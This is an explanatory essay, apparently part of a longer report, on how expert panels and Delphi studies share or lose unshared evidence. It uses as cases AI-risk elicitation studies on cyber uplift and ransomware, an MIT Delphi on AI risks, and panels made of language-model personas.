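The most direct remedy is to limit the panel to people who have clearance or have signed the same confidentiality agreement, so that they can discuss the evidence openly with each other. But recruiting takes longer, and the pool is smaller and probably more alike in background. Limiting the panel so that it can discuss a classified test result could exclude a security consultant who spent last month cleaning up after an attack. Readers outside the panel also have to take its estimate on trust.

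Alternatively, a member can report a conclusion without its grounds, which can lose much of the evidence's weight. Suppose a member has seen a secret test result that would occur 80% of the time if a model had some dangerous capability and 4% of the time if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. A panel that started at odds of 1 to 16 and saw the result should move to 56%. But suppose she can tell the others only that she has strong evidence, and they think people in her position say this one time in ten even when they have no such result, through error or exaggeration. They would then expect to hear it 82% of the time if the capability exists and about 14% of the time if it does not. Her remark therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 6 to 1, and the panel moves to 27%.

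The panel also can't tell whether two such reports are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, but outsiders don't know whether they found the same weaknesses. The discoveries confirm each other if the weaknesses are the same, but put more of the world's cryptography in doubt if they are different. A panel with a member from each company would have the same uncertainty.

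Conclusions given without their supporting details are also hard to interpret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be consistent, since a flaw could endanger military secrets long before it endangers online shopping, but readers can't check this without knowing which algorithms are affected.

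Dean notes that people outside the laboratory often pass on sensitive or uncertain information privately instead of raising it in a meeting. A panel member might do the same by telling one trusted person, such as an organiser with clearance. The panel then depends on that person's discretion and their judgement of how much the evidence should count.

Conditional questions avoid part of the problem. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the risk would be if AI matched a top team of virologists, and participants could answer without knowing whether it had. Someone with confidential knowledge of whether it had can later choose the answer that applies. The drawbacks are that the organisers have to think of the right condition in advance, that a very specific question may reveal confidential information, and that people may not believe their own conditional answers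 when the condition comes true. The unchanged median of 0.3% in the institute's later survey suggests that this last problem could be serious.

### Answers that nobody can check yet

Laboratory groups that have pooled all their facts can usually see which candidate is best. Some questions about AI are at least as clear-cut. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the attack on HAWK as extremely easy to verify. Anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help, but often a human expert must confirm that the theorem states what people think it states. A panel member with evidence like the HAWK attack can settle an argument by running a program, but if her evidence is more like the AES result, she needs colleagues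 who can follow the mathematics or are willing to trust her.

Estimates of harm are even harder to test. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark results translate into real-world risk. Two good pieces of evidence about biology already point to different conclusions. AI systems beat virologists on a written test about laboratory problems, but access to language models did not measurably help novices in Active Site's laboratory. Panelists could share both results in full and still disagree about what they mean for the risk of an attack in 2028.

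Waiting for outcomes won't settle which forecasts are more accurate. If one expert puts the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%, the first expects ten years without such an epidemic with a probability of 97%, and the second with a probability of 86%. Ten quiet years would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1. Reaching 2 to 1, the strength of a single private item in the five-expert example, would take about 57 quiet years.

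Unshared evidence is probably harder to use when nobody can check a panel's answer. One member who sees the solution to a checkable problem can win over the rest of the group, but without a way to check, she has only her credibility, and the majority has more of that. Agreement doesn't establish that a panel is right either. In the laboratory-trial survey, participants' estimates of outbreak risk fell into a notably narrower range after they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both together, we can't tell from the survey whether the results persuaded them or they drifted towards one another.

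Although nobody knows the true risk, organisers can still check whether participants respond to evidence as they said they would. Before the trial's results came out, the institute asked participants how various outcomes would change their estimates. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing that the language models had not measurably helped. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Keeping the same estimate may be reasonable for someone who had expected little from the trial. But if a participant had said beforehand that such a result would halve her estimate, keeping it the same would be a sign that she had heard the evidence and not weighed it.

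## Facilitated discussion

A facilitator decides what a panel talks about, in what order and for how long. She can use that control to get unshared evidence mentioned, repeated and written down, but she has much less influence over how members weigh it.

### What a facilitator can do

*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more of the facts that only they know if someone has told them before a meeting to try to recall relevant information. A facilitator can send that request with the briefing pack and collect the replies in a common evidence file, which every member reads before making an estimate.

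The file gives every expert evidence that only some of them had. If each expert who knows an item has a 30% chance of mentioning it, circulating an item that only one of the five knew raises the chance that it comes up from 30% to 83%. Experts can also check a written figure against its source. But the file includes only what experts recognise as evidence and are free to send.

In the meeting, the facilitator can ask each member in turn for evidence and its source before anyone shares an estimate. The order matters because people pay less attention to new facts once they know which answer the others prefer.

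A facilitator can also announce who is expert in what. *Expert roles and information exchange during discussion* (Stasser, 1995) tested this with students who solved a murder mystery in groups of three. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. Telling members privately about their own expertise didn't have the same effect. In a related experiment from the same year, Stewart and Stasser found that groups with announced experts also kept more of the unshared facts in their written record. Nobody else can confirm a fact that only one member has, but knowing that the member is the expert on it may substitute for confirmation.

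A facilitator should name a specialty for each member rather than announce a single expert. In another experiment, a third of the groups had an expert everyone could identify, a third had one nobody had identified, and a third had none. Experts contributed more information, especially when the group knew who they were, but they didn't get the other members to contribute more.

The facilitator's manner also matters. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, compared participative leaders, who draw contributions out of the group, with directive leaders, who steer it more firmly. Groups with participative leaders discussed more information, both shared and unshared. Directive leaders were more likely to repeat information, especially unshared information. Which style led to better decisions depended on what the leader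 knew beforehand.

A facilitator can combine both styles by inviting everyone to contribute and then repeating anything that only one person has said. There is less evidence for repeating than one might expect, because the leaders of the medical teams in the last section also repeated unshared facts, and this did not make the diagnoses more accurate. But it does give the other members another chance to hear the evidence and the note-taker another chance to write it down.

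### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, builds several of these techniques into a standard procedure. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it for questions with numerical answers. The organisers compile an evidence dossier with the experts' help and send it round before the meeting. At the meeting, each expert privately writes down a range and a central estimate. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers and asks the experts to explain the differences. During the discussion, a recorder fills in a set of templates that document the experts' reasons along with their numbers.

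SHELF then asks the group to agree on a single answer, which can encourage people to compromise. To prevent this, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the experts' judgements and hearing the whole discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions, but they have to agree on how this observer would weigh them.

Asking what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion is a promising approach to a hidden profile. In the five-expert example, each expert's own estimate is 11%, so any compromise between them is also 11%. An observer who had heard all five private items would say 67%, so the question lets the group give an answer that none of its members held. But the observer hears only what the experts say aloud. If two of the five items never came up, the best answer the group could give is 33%. The experts also have to agree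 in public, so a senior or stubborn member could decide the group's answer.

### An outlier among the earthquake experts

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of the lone dissenting expert in the 1980s. Two large studies estimated the chance of strong earthquake shaking at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, one run by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the nuclear regulator and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute for the power companies. Livermore's average estimates were much higher at many sites, in large part because one of its five experts on ground motion used a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others' models did.

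An invented example shows how one expert can dominate an average. Four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, more than 20 times the four experts' estimate, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The median is 1 in 100,000, so her estimate has no effect on it. If she has data that the others lack, using the median discards the most important evidence on the panel. But if her model is wrong, the average makes the plant look far more dangerous than it is. A formula can't distinguish between these cases because its only inputs are the five estimates.

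The regulator, the Department of Energy and the power companies' institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve this. The committee concluded in its 1997 report that the two studies differed largely because of how they had collected and combined judgements. It recommended a procedure that separates roles most panels mix together. A proponent argues for a particular model, a resource expert presents data, and an evaluator has to consider all the models and data and represent the range of views that informed specialists could reasonably hold. In the most elaborate version, a "technical facilitator/integrator" runs a series of workshops and is responsible for the combined result.

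Under these rules, an expert with an outlying view must first explain her model to people who can question it. She must then act as an evaluator and say how much weight the competing models deserve. If her view is still far from the others', the integrator can, as a last resort, give it less weight, but must justify this in writing. The others are therefore likely to hear her evidence before anyone discounts it.

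The full procedure can take years and cost millions of dollars. That delay is acceptable for earthquake hazard, which changes slowly, but an AI panel that took as long would probably produce an estimate for models no longer in use. A shorter panel could still separate the roles. For example, a member who ran an unpublished test could present it as a resource expert and answer questions before anyone, including her, says what it means for the risk.

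### The IDEA protocol

IDEA takes much less time. Murray and colleagues chose it for their AI risk models because there is little historical data on harm from AI, and other fields had already used it for similar problems. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a varied group of experts.
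2. Each expert investigates the question, asks for clarification if needed, and privately gives a best guess with a lower and an upper limit.
3. The organisers show the experts how their answers compare with everyone else's.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons and evidence, and each expert gives a second private answer.
5. A formula combines the second answers.

*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that combining experts' answers by formula is meant to limit groupthink, since no one has to accept a single group judgement. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* recommends showing the answers in anonymous charts, so that seniority and reputation don't affect how people judge them.

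Unshared evidence is most likely to be lost at step 3, because the experts see one another's numbers before they discuss the evidence. The numbers are anonymous, but the experts can still see what the majority thinks. An organiser could have the experts exchange evidence first without changing anything else in the protocol.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, collected both rounds of answers remotely, and later checked them against what happened. The combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and both individuals and groups improved in the second round.

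The reef study offers better evidence than most expert panels can, because its answers could be checked, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pooling unshared evidence. Hemming and colleagues say that the process also cleared up ambiguous wording, which would improve answers even if nobody learned a new fact about the reef. People may also do better by thinking again, as the clinicians did when they revised their diagnoses alone. To isolate the effect of discussion, the study would have needed some participants who answered twice without talking to anyone.

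*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, another test of IDEA, deliberately excluded some of the most valuable unshared evidence. Five groups judged 25 published research claims that other scientists had already tried to replicate. To keep participants who recognised a claim from giving away the answer, the facilitators asked anyone confident of knowing the outcome to stay out of the discussion. That is sensible in a test of judgement, but a risk panel needs people with such knowledge to share it. The facilitators also had a checklist, with guidance on considering counterfactuals and drawing out a range of opinions, and about 30 minutes for each claim.

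### Two groups in the SaferAI pilot

The SaferAI pilot gave its experts half that time. Nine of them attended a two-hour online workshop. For each of the five Cybench tasks, they had 7.5 minutes to read the material and make a private estimate, five minutes to read and discuss one another's estimates, and 2.5 minutes to revise. Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and putting members from both the public and private sectors in each. Each group had four or five people, so each person had little more than a minute to speak per task.

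Both groups received the same task descriptions, which the researchers had written with help from a language model and checked with one of Cybench's creators. These served as a kind of common evidence file, but included none of the experts' own material.

The published table covers seven experts because the researchers excluded two who had misinterpreted the question. Two of the seven gave no answers after the second task. Each entry shows one expert's first and final estimates of the cybercrime group's chance of success. The baseline chance without AI was 25%.

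| Task, from easiest to hardest | Group A, first → final (%) | Group B, first → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 → 28, 28 → 29, 35 → 28, 27 → 28 | 25 → 25.5, 75 → 30, 25.5 → 25.5 |
| 2 | 55 → 45, 40 → 41, 35 → 35, 42 → 45 | 27 → 27, 25.1 → 28, 30 → 28 |
| 3 | 40 → 40, 30 → 32, 50 → 45 | 30 → 30, 30 → 30 |
| 4 | 55 → 60, 40 → 55, 60 → 60 | 35 → 33, 32 → 33 |
| 5 | 65 → 70, 70 → 70, 75 → 75 | 37 → 38, 38 → 38 |

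The two groups' final answers averaged 28% and 27% after the first task, and 72% and 38% after the fifth. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have published a very different result and seen little disagreement about it.

Group A had concluded that a model that could solve hard problems would help many cybercriminals a great deal, because their technical skills are limited. Group B had concluded that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of skill at real malware development, which is messy and involves many connected problems. Group B also thought that few people know how to use a language model well for this kind of work.

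Some of these are factual claims that an expert might know from experience, such as how skilled a typical gang is. Neither group heard the other's case before giving its final answers. The two groups' odds on the fifth task differ by a factor of about 4, so two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the private ones in the five-expert example would have been enough to move group B to group A's answer. Nobody recorded whether anyone had such evidence. The five final answers average 58%, but none is between 38% and 70%.

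#### Did the groups differ from the start?

Perhaps the discussion had little to do with it, and the organisers had happened to put the more worried experts together. Of the estimates in the table, only the first ones on the first task came before any group discussion of a task. Leaving aside the expert who said 75%, group B's two members started at 25% and 25.5%, while group A's four started between 27% and 35%. Random assignment of these six people would put all four members of group A above both members of group B one time in 15, so this is weak evidence that the groups differed from the start.

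But the first task is a poor test. It was so easy that most of the experts thought a model that could solve it would barely help a criminal, and people with very different views of stronger models could have given the same answer. On the second task, the groups' estimates didn't overlap even before either group had discussed it, ranging from 35% to 55% in group A and from 25.1% to 30% in group B. Discussion could explain this whole gap only if talking about the first task for five minutes changed how people judged the second.

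Discussing each task also changed most answers only slightly. The table has 22 pairs of estimates from the second task on, and the estimate changed by at least five percentage points in only five of them. All five were in group A. The largest change was on the fourth task, where an expert went from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%.

There is some direct evidence of group influence, though. On the fifth task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from whether the task was hard to "is this challenge representative of a real network environment". This comment appears next to the expert's first estimate, which was supposed to be private but had already been shaped by the earlier discussions. The same expert had said they couldn't have solved the fourth task within four hours, so in group A they might well have given a much higher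 estimate.

Not all of group A's members were impressed at first either. The one who ended at 75% had written on the first task that the model would probably only help with skills the attackers already had. On the second task, another raised a version of group B's objection, that a "toy" program is easier to attack than a real one. This expert cut their estimate from 55% to 45% on that task but was at 70% by the fifth. Since the objection had come up in writing in group A, the groups may have differed less in which arguments they knew than in how much weight they gave them.

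Most likely, the groups differed somewhat from the start, and then neither had anyone to challenge the argument it had settled on. The organisers could have separated these two effects by collecting first estimates for all five tasks before any discussion. They could also have had each group read the other's argument and then answer again.

#### From 75% to 30%

The expert in group B who started at 75% on the first task ended at 30%, by far the largest change in the table. A misreading still seems the best explanation. The same expert's first estimate on the second task was 25.1%, the lowest in either group, and someone who believed that a weak model tripled a criminal's chance of success would be unlikely to say that a stronger one made no difference.

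The expert could also have given way to two colleagues who had both said about 25%, or learned something from them. The form had fields for a first estimate, a rationale and a final estimate, but none for why the estimate changed, so even a conscientious expert would have explained only the first number. Group A filled in 16 of its 17 rationales, while group B filled in three of 12, all by the same person. Readers know group B's argument mainly because the researchers summarised what its members had said aloud. A second box labelled "What changed your mind?" would have taken a few seconds per task to fill in.

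### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI's ransomware study, published in December 2025, fixed some of these problems. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts first answered the questions in their own time, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between them, and a rationale. They then met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and afterwards answered the questions again in private.

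The published summary of the workshop lists arguments for and against uplift for each part of the attack. On the number of attackers, for example, someone said that the hardest step in joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, and that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI wouldn't remove that barrier. Others thought that new criminals could work alone using old ransomware code, but someone replied that victims pay gangs that have a reputation. Another expert pointed out that eight sellers account for 80% of the listings for access to hacked networks.

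These look like facts that only one or two members would know, and here somebody shared them and wrote them down. The summary doesn't show how many of the nine already knew them or whose estimates they changed. It lists arguments about each part of the attack, so a reader can't match a given fact to a change in an estimate.

The facilitators concentrated on disagreements. That is a natural use of a short meeting, but it leaves agreement unexamined. In the five-expert example, all five say 11%, so the facilitator would move on to the next question. A facilitator should therefore save some time for questions on which everyone agrees, and ask what each person's estimate is based on.

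#### Should an outlier be unsure?

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their estimates were unusual. For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's plausible range and the distance between the best guess and the group's average. They calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert and called it "coherence to consensus". An expert who gives wide ranges when far from the average and narrow ones when close to it scores near 1. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

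The idea behind the measure is that you should be less sure of yourself if other competent people disagree with you. This is reasonable if everyone has the same information. Murray and colleagues say they assume equal access to information, but that assumption fails when an expert has evidence the others haven't seen.

Suppose one of the five experts has seen all five private items. She says 67% and the other four say 11%, so the average is 22%. She is 45 points from the average and her colleagues are 11 points from it, yet she has the best reason to give a narrow range. On another question, where she knows only what everybody knows, she would be close to the average and should give a wider range. Across many such questions, her ranges would be narrowest where she was furthest from the group, so her score would be negative and she would be rated the most overconfident person on the panel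 despite being the best informed.

A low score can therefore mean either that an expert knows more or that she is too sure of herself, so it would be a mistake to use it to decide whose estimates to give less weight. A facilitator could still calculate it between the rounds to decide whom to ask for evidence, since anyone who is confident and far from the average is a good person to ask.

#### What current models mean for these estimates

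Both studies asked about models that didn't yet exist. When SaferAI ran its calculations in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic tried, and the best system on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, had found 12.5% of them. Claude Mythos Preview has since got a perfect score on Cybench. The pilot's fifth task now describes real models, so anyone using the pilot today has to rely on the answers where its two groups differed by 34 points.

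The experts' rationales could also help with updating the ransomware estimates. An argument that depends on what AI models can do may be out of date, but one that depends on a gang's entry deposit may still hold.

### When estimates move closer together

The ransomware panel's answers moved closer together after the workshop. In *Scalable Delphi*, which compares the panel with groups of language models, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz report that the spread of answers fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. They conclude that the experts moved towards the panel's average without saying so, since only 0.6% of the experts' rationales mention the average or the feedback.

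Some researchers treat such narrowing as a sign of quality. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which used IDEA to judge how African wildlife responds to different land uses, reports in its technical validation that the standard error fell in the second round for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. It explains that discussion should make experts interpret the questions more consistently. Narrowing is a reasonable sign of that consistency, but it is little help in judging whether the experts shared what they knew.

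Suppose five experts start at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each moves halfway towards the average of 30%. They end at 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, so the spread has halved even though nobody has mentioned any evidence. In the original five-expert example, pooling all the evidence moves every expert from 11% to 67%, and the spread is zero both before and after. If only four of them share their items, those four end at 50% and the fifth at 67%, so the panel has learned a great deal but its spread has grown.

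A more informative check is whether any final estimate lies outside the range of the first ones. People who only compromise stay inside that range, whereas pooled evidence can move a whole panel beyond it, as when the panel moves from 11% to 67%. In the SaferAI pilot, none of the 29 final estimates in the published table falls outside the range of its own group's first estimates. Compromise would produce this result, but shared evidence could too, because a fact of modest strength could move an expert's estimate without taking it outside the range. An organiser who finds an estimate outside the range still has to ask what moved it, since a corrected misreading or a persuasive speaker could have the same effect.

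## The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, the experts write their answers instead of meeting, so nobody can interrupt, nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person, and a hundred experts can write at once. But they see one another's evidence only in the coordinator's summaries, so if the coordinator leaves out a fact, the other experts never learn it.

### Origins at RAND

RAND, the American research organisation where Delphi began, dates the method to the late 1940s. Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 paper describes an early trial in which seven experts took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer sent the group data that individual experts had asked for and considerations they had raised, while trying not to reveal anyone's conclusions.

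That design suits unshared evidence well because the coordinator circulates the experts' facts without their opinions. Coordinators now usually send the opinions too. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, recommends giving the experts summary statistics of the forecasts and an outline of the reasons for them.

*BARD* (2020), which describes software that helps groups reason about evidence, also covers a "real-time" version of Delphi that has no rounds. Participants see each other's responses immediately and can change their own at any time. This is faster, but if an expert adds a test result on the last afternoon, only participants who log in again will see it.

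### Feeding back numbers or reasons

Suppose the five experts in the worked example take part in a Delphi study where the coordinator sends back only numbers. All five answer 11%. The feedback shows a median of 11% and no spread, so none of them has a reason to change her answer. A coordinator who stops once the panel agrees would stop here. Further rounds wouldn't help, because nobody can tell from identical estimates that each one takes into account a different private item.

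Written reasons can reveal the experts' private items only if the experts mention them. An expert asked to explain her estimate of 11% will probably cite the model's poor results in the published tests, since they are why her estimate is low. Her private item points the other way, and she may leave it out as a minor qualification. The coordinator could then receive five explanations that all cite the same fact. It would be better to ask each expert for evidence on both sides and for anything she thinks the others may not have seen.

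The coordinator also has to keep the private items in the summary. A natural way to shorten the comments is to report the most common points. Here the published results come up five times and each private item once, so a coordinator who keeps only points that at least two experts made will drop all the private evidence.

| What the coordinator sends back | Private items each expert then knows | Second-round estimates |
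|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 1 | 11% |
| Numbers and the most common reason | 1 | 11% |
| Reasons, including two of the private items | 2 or 3 | 20% or 33% |
| Reasons, including all five private items | 5 | 67% |

In the third row, the two experts whose items the coordinator kept each learn one new fact, while the other three each learn two. The panel disagrees for the first time, but it is closer to the right answer than when it agreed.

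OTexts notes that a facilitator who compiles the feedback can spot valuable information that only some of the experts have. The facilitator should therefore look closely at any comment that only one person made, and usually pass it on word for word. The chapter also suggests an optional first round that only gathers information. Experts could then read one another's evidence before they commit to a number, and the experiments on first opinions suggest that this order is better.

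Sending numbers and reasons together also has a drawback, because people pay less attention to new facts when they know what the others prefer, which a histogram shows them. The coordinator could send the reasons first and hold back the numbers until everyone has revised, much as Dalkey and Helmer did.

Anonymity protects a junior expert with an unpopular result, but it makes the result harder to judge. Readers can't tell whether "I have seen a model do this" came from someone who runs such tests or someone who watched a video of one. They also can't ask how many attempts the model had unless the coordinator relays the question and the reply. The coordinator could attach a short description, such as "from someone who tests models for a living", but in a field this small that may be enough to identify the expert.

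### How well does it work?

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", whose members' separate answers the researchers combined, in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that met for ordinary discussion, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

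Counting wins ignores how large each win was, and these studies mostly weren't designed to test what happens to unshared evidence. In one large set of early experiments, students at UCLA gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. Feedback usually made the groups' estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. On questions like these, people's errors tend to fall on both sides of the truth, so moving towards the middle of the group's answers often helps, but in a hidden profile the middle is the wrong answer.

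Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original in important ways, which makes its results hard to generalise. Delphi was meant to pass reasons between specialists, so a laboratory study that feeds back only averages to students is a poor test of it and could make it look worse at spreading evidence than it is.

Researchers later studied why panellists change their answers between rounds. Rowe, Wright and McColl reported in 2005 that majority opinion strongly influenced panellists in the minority, even when the majority was wrong. Anonymity stops panellists from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still defer to the majority. In 2011, Bolger and Wright looked for ways to make panellists respond to the quality of the arguments instead.

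This can erase evidence that one person's estimate already reflects. In the earlier example, one expert has seen all five private items and says 67%, while the other four say 11%, for an average of 22%. If the coordinator sends back only numbers and she moves halfway towards her colleagues, she ends at 39% and the average falls to 17%. The panel would have done better to stop after the first round. If the feedback had included her reasons, the other four would have had grounds to move towards her.

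#### Typed discussion and hidden profiles

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that ran Delphi on a hidden profile. *BARD* observed in 2020 that researchers had not yet tested Delphi on complex reasoning problems. The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give each member different facts, send some groups numbers and other groups reasons, and count how many of the private facts still appeared in the last round.

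The closest evidence comes from studies of software that lets group members type comments to one another instead of talking. Dennis (1996), in *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, gave groups a hidden-profile task. Groups that talked exchanged only a small part of the available information and made poor decisions. Groups that typed exchanged more of it but failed to use it.

A follow-up, *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997), compared groups that had a clear majority and minority with groups in which no option had a majority. In both cases, groups that typed exchanged more information than groups that talked. Where there was a minority, the groups that typed also made better decisions, because typing helped the minority overcome the pull of the majority's preference, and they took no longer. Where no option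 had a majority, the groups that typed made worse decisions.

Neither study tested Delphi, since the group members typed directly to each other and then had to decide together. A Delphi panellist has days to read what the others wrote and never has to agree with them. That should help her use the information, but she may also leave the questionnaire until the deadline and skim it. The studies suggest that writing helps people share what they know, but organisers can't assume that the other participants will take it in.

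### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, is a far larger Delphi study. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and a 21.0% chance from cyberattacks and weapons.

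The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some were well placed to hold unshared evidence. Nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

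In a panel this large, experts have to share such evidence through the reasons they give, because one person's estimate barely changes the average. Eighty-four experts claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. If one of them had seen an alarming test result and raised her estimate by 30 percentage points, the average would have risen by about a third of a point. That is small compared with the 95% confidence interval around the average, which runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

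#### What the experts saw between rounds

After each of the first two rounds, the team sent the experts histograms of the ratings, along with the anonymized written comments. The team put a summary above the comments, prepared with help from language models. This arrangement is sensible for unshared evidence, because experts who read past the summary could still find an unusual comment that it had missed.

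Few people can have read all the comments. The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight risks, and the average risk had 96 experts. If half the experts on each risk wrote 100 words about its severity, someone with eight risks would have nearly 40,000 words to read, which would take more than two and a half hours. The comments on who was vulnerable or responsible would take more time, and many of the published comments are longer than 100 words.

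The comments show that some experts read and used the feedback. One said other experts' input had clarified that AI pollutes the information ecosystem at the point where companies deploy it, and rated those companies as primarily responsible. Another objected to a view that the "AI summary" had attributed to a single expert, that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model". So the summaries kept at least one view that only one expert had written down, but it was an opinion about whether AI has goals rather than a test result, and others may well have shared it.

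Other experts responded to the group's ratings. One disagreed with the median rating of AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, and explained why developers and deployers were the ones exposed. Another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Experts who moved towards the majority had no need to write a comment, so the comments are a poor guide to how common that was. In later rounds, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made keeping an old answer easier than reconsidering it.

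One comment on cyberattacks mentions unconventional methods of attack that "cyber professionals aren't even aware of". If that is right, it is the kind of evidence a panel needs, but the published comment doesn't name any of the methods. The expert may have thought the details too dangerous to write down, or may have had only a general impression, and in a meeting somebody could have asked the expert to explain.

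Another expert, drawing on first-hand work with tests that simulate attacks on AI projects, reported a strong trend towards tools that make cybercrime easier for beginners. The expert's paragraph appears word for word under three different risks in the supplement, each time attributed to an "anonymous expert". If it had been paraphrased differently each time, a reader could easily have counted one person's experience as three people's. Numbering the contributors would prevent this without revealing who they are, although the team left identifiers out of the excerpts to protect anonymity.

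#### What survives in the record

The supplement prints three to five comments for each risk, which the team chose for representativeness, distinctness, concreteness and clarity. "Representative" meant that the comment reflected a pattern across several experts, so a fact that only one of them knew was less likely to be chosen. The other criteria help somewhat, since distinctness favours reasoning that no other excerpt repeats and concreteness favours specific examples. Overall, the selection suits readers who want to know what the panel as a whole thought, but not those who want to know what it nearly missed.

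The supplement also describes the comments as coming from the second and third rounds and from a separate question about people's top concerns, so a reason someone gave only in the first round may not have been eligible. That matters most for the 58 people who did not complete all three rounds. Some excerpts mention a rating and how it changed. For example, one expert moved AI users up to "extremely vulnerable" because users enter sensitive data into systems they have little control over. But the supplement doesn't print the ratings alongside the excerpts, so a reader can match a reason to a change only where the expert mentioned both.

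The team has put the study's data online. If the files include every comment and link it to its round and the ratings, another researcher could look for reasons that only one expert gave and check whether ratings changed after those reasons circulated. That would be the best available test of whether a Delphi panel on AI risk uses unshared evidence.

Changes in spread would be a less useful test, and the main text reports only the final agreement. For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted answers as a consensus when at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell on the median itself. With 120 experts, the number for dangerous capabilities, 12 could disagree completely and the item would still count. The team didn't apply this rule to severity, where experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. The team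 suggests adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that Delphi exposed but could not settle.

### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi*. To get estimates faster and more cheaply, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. For questions about cyberattacks, they set up five personas, including a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory and a former intelligence analyst. All five received the same briefing, and each gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model, acting as coordinator, summarised the main arguments for higher and lower figures. The personas then answered again.

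Lorenz and Fritz used the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study to compare how much the persona and the model behind it affected the answers.

| Comparison | Difference in first round | Difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

On one model, the personas' answers started close together and ended nearly identical. The personas had almost no separate evidence to pool, so their agreement is not the sign of pooling that an organiser might see in a panel of human experts. A human malware specialist remembers years of cases that her colleagues never saw, but the malware specialist persona is a few lines of description. All five personas ran on the same model and were given the same briefing, so any information available to one was available to the other four.

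A persona may still lead the model to recall a fact that the other personas didn't bring up, and the feedback can then spread it. This is closer to one person remembering more on a second attempt than to five people combining what they know. Specialist personas made little difference to the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" on the questions from the SaferAI pilot, the estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, while the pilot's two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

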